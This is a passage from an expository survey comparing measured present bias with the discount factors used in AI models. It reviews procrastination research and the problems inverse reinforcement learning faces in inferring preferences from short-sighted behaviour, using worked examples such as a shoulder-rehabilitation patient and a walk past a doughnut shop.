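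This is strong evidence about money questions that ask people to compare delays of different lengths, but it is weaker evidence against the effort experiments. At Berkeley, participants answered the same questions twice, with the two work dates a week apart both times. If people misjudge how much a week's delay matters, they should misjudge it in both rounds.

Gabaix and Laibson's model can still explain the change, because a person knows how unpleasant today's work is but must guess about next week's. However, the patient person in their model has no wish to restrict her future choices, and in the Berkeley experiment the people who cut their work most were more likely to accept such a restriction. The differences between money, work and consumption also suggest that difficulty is not the only cause, since the questions are about equally complicated. A supporter of the complexity account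 could answer that hardly anyone paid for commitment and that money differs from work because people can store it. Both explanations probably account for part of the measured β, but these experiments do not show how much each accounts for.

If the shoulder patient discounts recovery because it is vague, a clearer picture of what it will be like should help, but this may do little if she dislikes effort more when it is immediate.

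### From β to behaviour

Under the delay rule, a person puts a job off when a day's delay loses her less than *c*(1 − β)/β. The last column applies this rule to a job with an effort cost of 9, to give a sense of how much these estimates differ.

| Estimate | β | She waits if a day's delay loses less than | When *c* is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, average of many studies | 0.938 | 0.07*c* | 0.6 |
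| Work, Augenblick and Rabin's experiment | 0.83 | 0.20*c* | 1.8 |
| Non-monetary rewards, average | 0.75 | 0.33*c* | 3.0 |
| Work that is certain to count | 0.281 | 2.6*c* | 23 |

A modeller who took β from money experiments would therefore set the threshold for delay at about a third of what the effort experiment implies. Uncertainty within a single row also matters, because the confidence interval for non-monetary rewards corresponds to thresholds from 0.17*c* to 0.56*c*.

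The last row is hard to believe of people in general. Someone with a β of 0.281 would put off an unpleasant phone call even if each day's delay were twice as bad for her as making the call. The β of ½ in Kleinberg and Oren's examples is also lower than most estimates for work. It gives a threshold of *c*, five times the threshold for 0.83, so the students and engineers in their examples procrastinate more readily than typical participants would.

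The gap is much larger for the γ values that some AI researchers use. The next table compares the weight of a later reward in the shoulder model, in Aouad and colleagues' model of workers, and under a β of 0.83 with δ set to 1 as the Berkeley estimates suggest.

| Model | 1 step away | 7 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "Farsighted" patient, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
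| "Myopic" patient, γ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0000001 |
| Workers who consider only the present step | 0 | 0 |

The measured weight is about eight times the myopic patient's after one step and about eight million times after seven. Even a β of 0.281 is nearly three times the myopic patient's weight after one step. No other constant γ fits well either. For example, a γ of 0.83 matches the measured weight after one step, but after seven it gives a weight of 0.27, which is too low. The effort experiments mostly cover days and weeks, so they cannot rule out heavy discounting of rewards years away, but a programme of exercises falls within their range.

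The patient with a γ of 0.1 never found the exercises worth doing. With the same values of 10 for recovery and 1 for each week of exercise, a patient with a β of 0.83 thinks the programme is worth doing when recovery is nine weeks away, since 8.3 − 1 − 0.83 × 8 is still positive. But if she would lose less than about 0.2 by waiting a week, she would rather start next week, and she will probably expect to do so.

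## What studies of procrastination show about the model

In the experiments that measured β, people divided up work over a week or two. These experiments did not test whether people with a stronger bias put things off more in ordinary life. Procrastination researchers have tried to find out by measuring how steeply people discount and then recording when they get round to a real task.

### When waiting counts as procrastination

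In the standard definition, which *Cross-Subject Predictive Validity for Learning Outcomes of Delayed Start Behavior* (2026) quotes, people procrastinate when they "voluntarily delay an intended course of action" while expecting to be worse off for it. A patient who never meant to exercise is therefore not procrastinating, and neither is one whose physiotherapist cancelled. *Trajectories of procrastination among Swedish University students over one academic year* also excludes strategic delay (delay for a good reason). Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, describe the most awkward case for researchers, in which a task takes more effort on some days than on others and waiting for an easy day may be the best plan.

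"Worse off" is ambiguous for someone with present bias, because on the evening she skips her exercises, she prefers to skip them. The definition fits her if "worse off" means worse by the preferences she has in advance, when β applies equally to the effort and the benefit.

The definition depends on intentions and expectations, but most studies record only dates. Anyone who finishes late can look like a procrastinator.

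### Discounting effort faster than reward

Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured discounting and delay separately in the same people. They suspected that postponing a task makes its effort seem much smaller but its reward only slightly smaller.

Participants first put prices on rewards and efforts, saying for example how many pieces of sushi were worth €5 and how many sit-ups would be fair for a payment of €5. They then made imaginary choices, either between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as 5 pieces of sushi now or 10 in a week, or between a smaller effort soon and a larger one later. Of the 43 people in the main experiment, 27 made these choices in a brain scanner.

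From the choices, Le Bouc and Pessiglione estimated two hyperbolic constants for each person, *k*ᵣ for reward and *k*ₑ for effort. The value of doing a task in *d* days is then

*R*/(1 + *k*ᵣ*d*) − *c*/(1 + *k*ₑ*d*),

where *R* is the reward, which comes as soon as the task is done. On average, people discounted effort more steeply than reward.

Suppose a task has a reward of 10 and an effort cost of 6, so doing it now is worth 4. If *k*ᵣ is 0.05 a day and *k*ₑ is 0.5, doing it tomorrow is worth 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, and the person puts it off. If both constants are 0.5, doing it tomorrow is worth only 2.7, and she does it now. A single γ or β would also make her do it now, because it would shrink the reward and the effort by the same proportion. Separate rates can therefore explain why people put off tasks with immediate rewards, such as redeeming a gift voucher. Ordinary present bias cannot easily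 explain this.

In the laboratory test, participants made 150 choices about whether to do a task and collect its reward now or the next day. They had agreed to come in on both days, and learned only afterwards that they would not have to do the tasks. People with a higher *k*ₑ chose "tomorrow" more often. A regression on age, gender, *k*ₑ, *k*ᵣ and the discount rate for punishments such as mild electric shocks accounted for 24 per cent of the differences between people in how often they chose "tomorrow", and only *k*ₑ was a significant predictor (p = 0.017).

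The model was much less successful with individual choices. Using the constants from the earlier task, it predicted 57 per cent of them correctly after adjusting for how often people chose each option, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

For the home test, participants had 30 days to fill in ten administrative forms, such as a passport renewal, and email them back. They believed they would lose their payment for the whole study, €25 or €75, if they missed the deadline. Six people never returned the forms and were excluded from the analysis. Among the other 37, *k*ₑ was again the only significant predictor. Its correlation with the delay was 0.35, compared with −0.07 for *k*ᵣ.

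Le Bouc and Pessiglione also compared two accounts of how people delay. In the first, a person picks the best date at the start and keeps to it. In the second, she compares today with all the remaining days, every day until she acts. The second account fitted the data better, which supports the idea that people put a task off one day at a time. Its predicted delays had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ones, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation.

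How fast effort fades with distance therefore predicted procrastination, and the effort cost *c* did not. The study could not show whether people with a higher *c* procrastinate more, because the researchers adjusted the amount of work to each person's ratings. Within each person, *c* did matter, since people postponed tasks more often when they took more effort.

The samples are small, as Le Bouc and Pessiglione acknowledge, and leaving out the six people who never sent the forms may have removed the worst procrastinators. *k*ₑ may also reflect more than impatience. In a pilot with eight people, each effort had a fixed date, and people showed no preference for later dates. If anything, they leaned towards getting the work over with, like Freeman and Laughren's participants. When the researchers changed the question so that people could do the work at any time before the date, people preferred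 later dates. But a later deadline also gives them more freedom to pick a convenient day. Someone who is not impatient but has an unpredictable diary would value that freedom, and the model would record it as a high *k*ₑ.

### Impatience about money

In *Procrastination and Impatience*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) studied 284 MBA students at the University of Chicago. The students had earned money in laboratory games and could take a cheque that day or a larger one in two weeks. About 13 per cent of them wouldn't wait even for 12 per cent more money.

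Reuben and colleagues compared these choices with records of how long students delayed three tasks. Students who had applied to the university in the last of three rounds had a two-week discount rate 3.5 percentage points higher than those who had applied in the first. Students who were slow to play an online game, in which early players had more chances to win a prize, also tended to be more impatient, but this was statistically significant only after adjusting for factors such as gender and the amount of money at stake. Impatience had no clear relationship with how long students took to finish a compulsory survey, where finishing early brought no advantage.

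This pattern fits the theory that impatience leads to procrastination when delay is costly. But students may apply late for many reasons, and the result for applications weakened considerably when the researchers added 148 students who had not played the game.

Of the 102 students who turned down a return of at least 2 per cent for waiting two weeks and received their cheque the same day, 58 per cent took more than two weeks to cash it, and 31 per cent took more than four. A naive present-biased person might do this, taking the cheque because she expects to go to the bank the next day and then putting off the trip.

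If so, the most impatient students should have been the slowest to cash their cheques, but discount rates were almost unrelated to cashing speed. Reuben and colleagues suggest that differences in how inconvenient the bank was may have hidden the link. They found a strong relationship when they replaced each student's measured discount rate with one predicted from the three records of delay. However, this mostly shows that people who are slow at other things are slow to cash cheques, which the researchers had already found.

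Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, looked at how students spread their work over a term. Psychology students at New York University had to take part in seven hours of research within 109 days. Zhang and Ma divided the seven hours into half-hour units and averaged the days on which each student completed them. Two students who finish on day 100 can have very different averages, perhaps 50 for one who worked steadily and 95 for one who left nearly everything to the end.

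Among 84 students, this average correlated at 0.28 with how steeply they discounted money, so discounting accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in it. Discounting had a correlation of 0.21 with both the day students finished and their own reports of procrastinating, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Zhang and Ma take this as a sign that the average is a better measure, but in a sample of 84, a correlation of 0.21 is hard to tell apart from one of 0.28.

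Some of the late work may also have been planned. Students got their credit at the end of the course no matter when they did the hours, so anyone who discounts future effort, even at a constant rate, has a reason to schedule the work late. A student who follows such a plan is not procrastinating. But most students strongly agreed that waiting increased the risk of not finishing, and those who worked later tended to describe themselves as procrastinators (a correlation of 0.42).

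These studies make it likely that discounting has something to do with procrastination. But knowing a patient's discount rate for money would barely help a modeller predict when she will start her exercises.

### Different people who finish on the same days

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that researchers cannot work out β from completion dates alone, without questionnaires, when the effort cost varies from day to day and they cannot observe it.

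Suppose Ann and Beth each have three days to send in a form, and pay a fine worth 10 if they miss the deadline. Each day is equally likely to be quiet, ordinary or frantic, and they find out which only that morning. The form has an effort cost of 2 on a quiet day and 12 on a frantic one. On an ordinary day, the effort cost is 8 for Ann and 5 for Beth. Ann has no present bias, Beth has a β of 0.8, and δ is 1 for both.

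On day 3, Ann compares the effort with a fine of 10, so she does the form if the day is quiet or ordinary. On day 2, the effort or fine she will face if she waits averages (2 + 8 + 10)/3 = 6.7, so she does the form only if the day is quiet. For Beth, the day 2 average is 5.7, but she gives it only 0.8 of its weight, or 4.5, so she too does the form only if the day is quiet. The table shows the highest effort each would accept on each day.

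| Day | Ann (β = 1) | Beth (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |

Both women send the form on the first quiet day, or on day 3 if that day is ordinary. If they have the same sequence of days, they finish on the same date. (Beth's figures assume that she is sophisticated, but she would finish on the same days if she were naive.)

Only Beth procrastinates, and only when day 2 is ordinary. Her effort cost for doing the form then is 5, less than the 5.7 she can expect from waiting, and in advance she would have wanted to do it then. Ann is right to wait, because her effort cost of 8 is more than the 6.7 she can expect from waiting. An observer who knew their effort costs could tell the two apart, but not from the dates alone.

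Heidhues and Strack show that this holds more generally. Suppose a person's effort cost is drawn from the same distribution every day, and her chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. Then for practically any β and δ, some distribution of effort costs explains her behaviour exactly, whether she is fully naive or fully sophisticated. They also prove that people become more likely to act as the deadline approaches whatever their β, so a last-minute rush is not evidence of present bias.

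In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.8, and their effort costs have different ranges. On any given day, if they haven't yet paid, their chances of paying differ by at most half a percentage point.

Researchers can still estimate β by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, but the estimate then depends on the shape they assume. Heidhues and Strack simulate a person with no present bias (β = 1) and a researcher who knows the person's exact chance of finishing on each of five days and the average and spread of her payoffs. Assuming any of four standard but incorrect shapes gives the researcher an estimate of β between 0.56 and 0.82. The upper end of that range is close to what the effort experiments found, so the researcher could easily miss the mistake.

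Asking people each day what they would pay to have someone else do the task would help. In the same example, five days of answers give almost no information about β, but twenty days give a good estimate if the researcher already knows δ.

### Students who set their own deadlines

A wish for deadlines might reveal present bias, even if dates cannot. Bisin and Hyndman asked 278 students to alphabetise lists of 150 or 200 words at home. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Some could set themselves earlier deadlines, and would lose the payment if they missed them.

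Of the students with one list, 31 per cent set themselves an earlier deadline. Of those with three, between 33 and 62 per cent set one for the first list, depending on the session. But the deadlines didn't help. With three lists, students who could set deadlines completed 37 per cent of the lists, compared with 41 per cent when the experimenters set evenly spaced deadlines and 47 per cent when there was only the final deadline. The difference between 37 and 47 per cent was statistically significant. With a single list, more students finished when they could set a deadline (57 against 46 per cent), but this could have been chance.

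Bisin and Hyndman used students' survey answers to predict who would set a deadline, and classed those more likely than not to do so as present-biased. This group finished later than the others when there was one list, but not when there were three. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves.

That conclusion depends on labelling students who set deadlines as present-biased, which is doubtful. These students described themselves as less conscientious, but they also had more assignments, belonged to more clubs and spent more time socialising, so the label may partly reflect how busy they were. Heidhues and Strack also prove that when each day's effort cost is independent of the last, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline for a single task, because it takes away chances of an easy day. Wanting a deadline is therefore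 evidence of present bias only if costs follow some other pattern. Bisin and Hyndman's model does allow one day's cost to depend on the previous day's.

The students' expectations may explain more. They put their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 per cent, yet completed fewer than half the lists. The software showed when a list contained a mistake but not where, and many students gave up. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 per cent never attempted the second. Students who started a few hours before a deadline had less than an even chance of finishing, so an early deadline was risky for anyone who underestimated how long the corrections would take. In the shoulder model, a patient who gives up after a bad week moves to the state of having quit, and a stricter schedule could make her quit sooner.

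### Optimism about free time

The Berkeley experiment does not rely on finishing dates alone, because it asked people about the same work both in advance and on the day. But people may also cut back on the day because they are busier than they expected. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, argue that someone who is always too optimistic about her free time will keep changing her plans in this way, even with a β of 1.

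They model a person who splits ten tasks between Monday and Wednesday evenings, where the unpleasantness of an evening grows with the square of everything she has to do in it. She plans to do five tasks each evening. If nothing else comes up, present bias with β = 0.8 makes her do 4.4 on Monday. Someone without present bias would also do 4.4 if an unexpected chore worth about 1.1 tasks came up that evening. Over time, such changes of plan cancel out for someone who forecasts accurately, because she gets pleasant surprises as often as unpleasant ones, but they don't cancel out for an optimist.

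The two explanations differ in the effect they imply when people learn about their past behaviour. A naive person with present bias may realise that her β is lower than she thought, and may then want commitment. But her β stays the same, so when the evening comes she will still put off as much work as before. An optimist who learns that her evenings are busier than she assumed should make more realistic plans and put off less. She has no particular reason to pay for commitment.

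Breig and colleagues tested this with 209 students over two weeks. On Monday morning, students divided ten tedious computer tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening, and on Monday evening they could change the split. At the start of the second week, a random half of the students saw a neutral summary of how they had changed their split and how their bedtimes compared with their plans.

Among students who saw no summary, each task put off in the first week was associated with another 0.33 tasks put off in the second. The summary removed this relationship, as optimism predicts. For each task students had put off, the summary also increased their demand for commitment by about 0.44 tasks, as present bias predicts. Outside the experiment, students went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than planned, and those who saw the summary became better at predicting their bedtime.

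Breig and colleagues classify 39 per cent of those who had changed their allocation as optimists, 25 per cent as present-biased, 21 per cent as both and 15 per cent as neither. These shares are uncertain. Only about 30 per cent of students changed their allocation in the first week, so the classification probably rests on about 30 people who saw the summary, each compared with a single similar student who did not see it. If every difference were random, roughly a quarter of people would fall into each group.

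*Motivated Procrastination* provides separate evidence that optimism contributes to procrastination. In this four-week experiment, people had to complete a tedious task of unknown length. When the researchers gave them more room for wishful thinking about how much work there was, they became more optimistic and put off more of it. This gives good reason to think that present bias is not the whole explanation, since neither the work nor people's impatience had changed. The experiment does not show whether present bias or optimism is more common.

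*Future optimism group based on the chronological stress view* found that people who were optimistic about their future stress were less likely to be severe procrastinators, so not every kind of optimism leads to delay. In a model of delay, the person has to believe something more specific than that life will get less stressful, such as that next Tuesday evening will be free.

### Uncertainty and bad feelings

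People may also change their plans because they never felt sure of them. Most experiments ask participants for a single prediction of what they will do, so participants cannot say how unsure they are. *Beliefs about Choice Reversals* (Coutts and Toussaert, 2025) describes a registered experiment that will measure people's uncertainty about their own later choices.

People with present bias should mostly cut back on the work they had planned, whereas people who are simply uncertain should change their plans in both directions and want to keep their options open. The results from the first week of Breig and colleagues' experiment seem to fit uncertainty better. About 15 per cent of students put work off, but another 15 per cent brought it forward, and the average change was close to zero. Although 28 per cent were willing to do at least one extra task to commit themselves, 22 per cent were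 willing to do one to stay flexible.

Many psychologists see procrastination as a way of escaping bad feelings, such as fear of failure. Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl argue that people put off a task that makes them anxious or bored because avoiding it improves their mood at once. According to *Writers Gonna Wait* (2021), a paper on why writers put off writing, some people also delay to have an excuse if they do badly.

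An economist could reply that anxiety is part of the effort cost *c*, which present bias then magnifies, but the two accounts make different predictions. If mood is the cause, someone upset by an argument at home should be more likely to put off an unrelated task, and cheering her up should make her less likely to delay, even though the task is no easier. Thinking about a task can also cause bad feelings. In Le Bouc and Pessiglione's model, reminders reduce delay because people reconsider the task more often, but a reminder that brings back the anxiety might lead someone to mute the reminders instead.

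The evidence on feelings is suggestive but not strong. The Swedish study cites small correlations between procrastination and depression, anxiety and stress, which could arise because putting things off makes people miserable. Le Bouc and Pessiglione found that a tendency to postpone punishments did not predict procrastination, which seems to be evidence against explaining procrastination by a general habit of avoiding unpleasantness. But people who discounted punishments steeply also tended to discount effort steeply (a correlation of 0.61), and the two effects are hard to separate with 43 participants.

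If the shoulder patient is too optimistic about her evenings, a record of when she exercised last week may lead her to choose better times. If she is afraid of damaging her shoulder, one supervised session may get her started, even though the exercises take as much work as before.

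## Inferring what a short-sighted person wants

Finishing dates alone do not reveal a person's β. Inverse reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it involves inferring from behaviour both how a person decides and what she wants. Most methods assume how she decides and infer only what she wants.

The shoulder model shows the effect of a wrong assumption. Suppose an app has followed a patient through several injuries. She skips her exercises when recovery is four or more weeks away and does them when it is three weeks away or less. Her true γ is 0.6, each week of exercise has an effort cost of 1, and recovery is worth 10 to her. The app doesn't know how much recovery is worth to her, so it infers this from her choices, using the earlier formula for the value of completing the programme.

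| γ the app assumes | Values of recovery that fit her behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 to 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 to 10.5 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 14 to 30 |

An app that assumes a γ of 0.9 infers that she cares roughly half as much about her shoulder as she really does. At that γ, a six-week programme is worth starting only if recovery is worth more than 8.8, so the app would treat skipping it as the right choice and leave her alone. Assuming 0.7 is also wrong, but the resulting range for how much she values recovery still includes the true value.

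### The walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues infer the bias together with the person's wants instead of fixing it in advance. In their main example, Alice can eat at a vegetarian cafe or at either of two identical branches of a doughnut shop. She sets out for the cafe by the shortest route but goes into one of the doughnut shops on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she should have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

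An example with made-up distances shows how a hyperbolic discounter could do this. Suppose the first branch is five steps from her starting point and the cafe is eight. After five steps towards the cafe, the second branch is one step away and the cafe is three. Let *k* be 1 and a doughnut be worth 10. At the start, the nearest doughnut is worth 10/6 = 1.67 to her, so she heads for the cafe only if it is worth more than 15, since 15/9 is also 1.67. One step from the second branch, the doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5, and she gives in if the cafe is worth less than 20, since 20/4 is also 5. Her walk therefore implies that the cafe is worth between 15 and 20 to her.

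That range depends on *k*. If *k* is 2, the cafe must be worth between 15.5 and 23.3. If *k* is 0.1, no value fits, because anyone patient enough to set out for the cafe would also walk past the doughnuts. An observer therefore has to infer *k* and the person's tastes together.

Alice is naive, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. If the cafe is worth 19 to both of them, Beth knows that she would stop at the second branch if she took the short route. A ten-step detour that avoids both branches is worth 19/11 = 1.73 to her, slightly more than going straight to the first branch, so she takes the detour. Without the detour, she would settle for the nearest doughnut.

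To work backwards from a walk to the person who took it, Evans and colleagues list many possible people. Each has a set of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a value of *k*, a level of random error, and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). The program starts by treating all values within set limits as equally likely. It then calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed walk, and raises the probability of those who probably would have. For Alice's walk, it infers that she either makes many random errors or is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than doughnuts.

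In another test, the same person makes three trips, eating doughnuts twice and going to the cafe once, by the long route. An algorithm without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the cafe trip as an error. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, since the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. This probability rises if large random errors have a lower prior probability.

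Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 27 of them (54 per cent) said she preferred the cafe. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the model, but it does suggest that many of the 50 were not simply counting visits.

In other experiments, the judges' explanations depended on what they knew about the walker. A group of 120 people who had already seen her choose the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's. People without this history more often wrote that she didn't know about the closer branch or liked the second one better. Similarly, an app with only a few days of data on a new patient has little basis for favouring short-sightedness over other explanations.

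These experiments test whether the algorithm infers preferences as people do. They can't show whether either is right, because the walkers are invented and have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

### Assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues got round this problem by simulating people whose rewards they had set. Like the doughnut walks, their study is an early demonstration on small artificial problems. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried a reward of one of four sizes, giving 64 possible combinations. An algorithm used up to 30 of a simulated person's steps to assign a probability to each combination.

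They scored it by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and treating all 64 combinations as equally likely scores 4.16. Besides the three kinds of short-sightedness described earlier, the simulated biases included optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events.

When the algorithm assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour, because a wrong model can produce confident mistakes. With four possible rewards, an even guess gives a log loss of 1.39, but an algorithm that assigns a 1 per cent probability to the true one scores 4.6. In one example, a person with a horizon of four steps walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far off for her to consider. The algorithm infers that the small reward is nearly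 as good as the large one.

Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming random error, as with the patient whose γ the app took to be 0.7. Even mistaking a short horizon for a low γ, or the reverse, worked better than assuming random error. A rough estimate of a patient's γ may therefore still be useful. But Chan and colleagues did not simulate anyone with present bias, and their hyperbolic person never reverses her preference in the basic test, so their results don't show whether a low γ is an acceptable substitute for the present bias that the effort experiments found.

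They also found that a short-sighted person's choices can reveal more about what she wants than a rational person's. Suppose the shoulder patient's recovery is four weeks away and worth either 10 or 20 to her. With a γ of 0.9, she exercises in both cases, so the app can't infer the value from her choice. With a γ of 0.6, she exercises if recovery is worth 20 and skips if it is worth 10, so an app that knows her γ can infer the value from a single choice.

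In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge between two others, and an algorithm tried to infer which of four possible rewards the driver had. The rewards differed in how much weight they gave to keeping a target speed. Drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged whatever their reward, so the algorithm learned almost nothing from them. Its log loss was 1.383 for these drivers, compared with 1.386 for an even guess among the four rewards. The log loss was 0.824 at 5 steps and 0.690 at 3 steps, which is about what the algorithm would score if it had ruled out two of the four rewards.

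The algorithm knew each driver's horizon exactly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from irrational behaviour requires a precise model of it. The simulation also moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so the longest horizon was 0.7 seconds, whereas Kim and colleagues found that real drivers and pedestrians look several seconds ahead.

### How far small errors spread

No model of a person will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) therefore ask how errors in the model lead to errors in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the person's actual choices become less likely under the model.

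Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, a model can match a person's real behaviour as closely as you like in every situation and still lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Suppose a woman picks a point on a line from 0 to 1 and tends to pick points near her favourite. She picks 1, so an observer infers that her favourite is 1. But her favourite might be close to 0, and she might have an odd attraction to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, she almost never lands in it, so the observer's model of her is nearly perfect even though it fails at the point she happened to pick.

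Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points where someone has observed them. Hong and colleagues show that under two assumptions the damage is limited. If *D* is the divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

2*D*/*m*,

where *m* is a positive number that measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the reward moves away from its best value. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

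One assumption is that, with the correct model of the person, exactly one reward explains the data best. The other is that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward, meaning its logarithm curves downwards everywhere by at least *m*. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it must not become more attractive as the reward rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her more likely to choose vanilla.

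With plenty of data, the limit follows from comparing how well the inferred and true rewards fit the behaviour under the same wrong model. The inferred reward fits at least as well as the true one, but better by at most *D*, because no model predicts behaviour better on average than the correct one. The fit falls steeply on either side of its peak, so when *D* is small the two rewards must be close together.

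The second assumption can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

For a wrong discount factor, they also put a limit on *D* itself. If the assumed factor is γ₁, the true one is γ₂, there are *A* actions and no reward is larger than *R*, then *D* is at most

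2*AR*|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With the shoulder patient's two actions, a largest reward of 10 and factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the formula gives 300. By comparison, a model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to everything the patient did would have a divergence of about 14. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed γ approaches the true one, but it puts almost no useful limit on the error when the two differ by a realistic amount. In their simulated grid tasks with short-sighted people, the errors grew gradually as the gap widened.

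The researchers tested the result on human behaviour with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The ten players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined play, then tried to infer the pad's position from it. They began with a model of a near-perfect player and mixed in more and more of the imitation. As the model came closer to human play, the error in the inferred position shrank without sudden jumps.

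This is reassuring when the model improves by moving steadily towards the right answer. Researchers who replace one theory of behaviour with another have no guarantee that their model will improve this way. In addition, the players' mistakes were about physics, so the test provides little evidence about people who neglect the future.

### When two different wishes produce the same behaviour

It is a strong assumption that one reward best explains the data from a short-sighted person. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider naive people, sophisticated people and people who stick to their original plan even after their preferences have changed. They find that even with unlimited data, and knowing exactly how such people discount and how often they make random errors, an observer can't learn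 enough to say what a person should do if she discounted differently.

For example, suppose a woman with a β of ½ and a δ of 1 usually decides not to book a class. Booking might have an effort cost of 3 today and bring a benefit of 4 tomorrow, which makes it worth −3 + ½ × 4 = −1 to her. Or it might have an effort cost of 1 today and bring no benefit, which also makes it worth −1. She behaves the same way in both cases, and even books by mistake equally often. But if an assistant gives both days equal weight, booking is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the assistant can't determine from her behaviour whether to encourage her.

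Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where actions make a difference, unless the assistant's γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step. It therefore affects exponential discounters too if the assistant's γ differs from theirs. If the assistant uses their γ, however, which matches them at every delay, it can recover the right plan. No γ matches a hyperbolic or present-biased person at every delay, and in some environments even the one that matches the next step leads to the wrong plan.

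The assistant can tell the two cases apart by asking the woman on Monday about booking on Wednesday, because β then applies to both the effort and the benefit. Booking is worth ½ × (−3 + 4) = ½ in the first case and ½ × (−1) = −½ in the second, so she would want to book only in the first. People in the Berkeley experiment answered the same kind of question about their work a week ahead. An app may therefore learn more from asking a patient about next week than from watching what the patient does for many more days.

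Outside knowledge of the rewards can also help. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues shows that in the standard setting, the reward is fully determined if the observer knows a policy whose average reward is zero in every state. The table of assumed γ values at the start of this section relied on similar assumptions, that skipping is worth nothing and that every week of exercise has the same effort cost.

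### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Skalse and Abate's observer knows how the person discounts. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer who doesn't know how the person decides can make any reward fit any behaviour. The paper describes a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and so includes all her biases.

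Choosing the simplest pair of preferences and decision rule that fits a person's behaviour may not reveal what she wants, because several very simple pairs can fit. A patient who always skips her exercises might like skipping and always do what she likes best at that moment, hate skipping and always do what she likes least, or want nothing and skip by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These odd explanations add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as short as possible. A realistic account, in which she wants to recover but gives too much weight to the present, probably takes longer to write down. Reversing both the reward and the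 planner gives another explanation of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this but argue that no reasonable language would work that way. In practice, researchers consider only a limited set of planners. Evans and colleagues considered a short list of types, and economists consider planners described by β and δ.

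But then the inference depends on the list, because the data alone cannot settle it. The Berkeley researchers attributed people's change of plan to β by assuming that their dislike of the task had not changed, but people whose dislike rose on the day would have given the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. They suggest starting from the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which makes the doughnut judges more relevant than they first seem. Whether the patient's long-run wish should then prevail is a separate question.

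### People who forget and people who are still learning

More recent papers have added explanations for bad choices other than impatience. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who has a faulty memory but makes the best decisions she can. Someone who forgets where she last used her phone will search in places that seem odd but make sense given what she remembers. In the paper's simulation, a walker sees an object in one room and must remember it to choose the matching end of a corridor. The method keeps a set of guesses about how fast the walker's memory fades and, for each guess, a set of possible memories. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was more likely. It recovered the true rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps.

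That is about the amount of data a health app can expect. However, Zhu and colleagues gave the method a correct model of how the environment worked and what form the forgetting took, and they tested it only on simulated people. A patient who skips exercises because she forgets them needs a reminder, but an app that models only γ and *c* could not identify forgetting as the cause.

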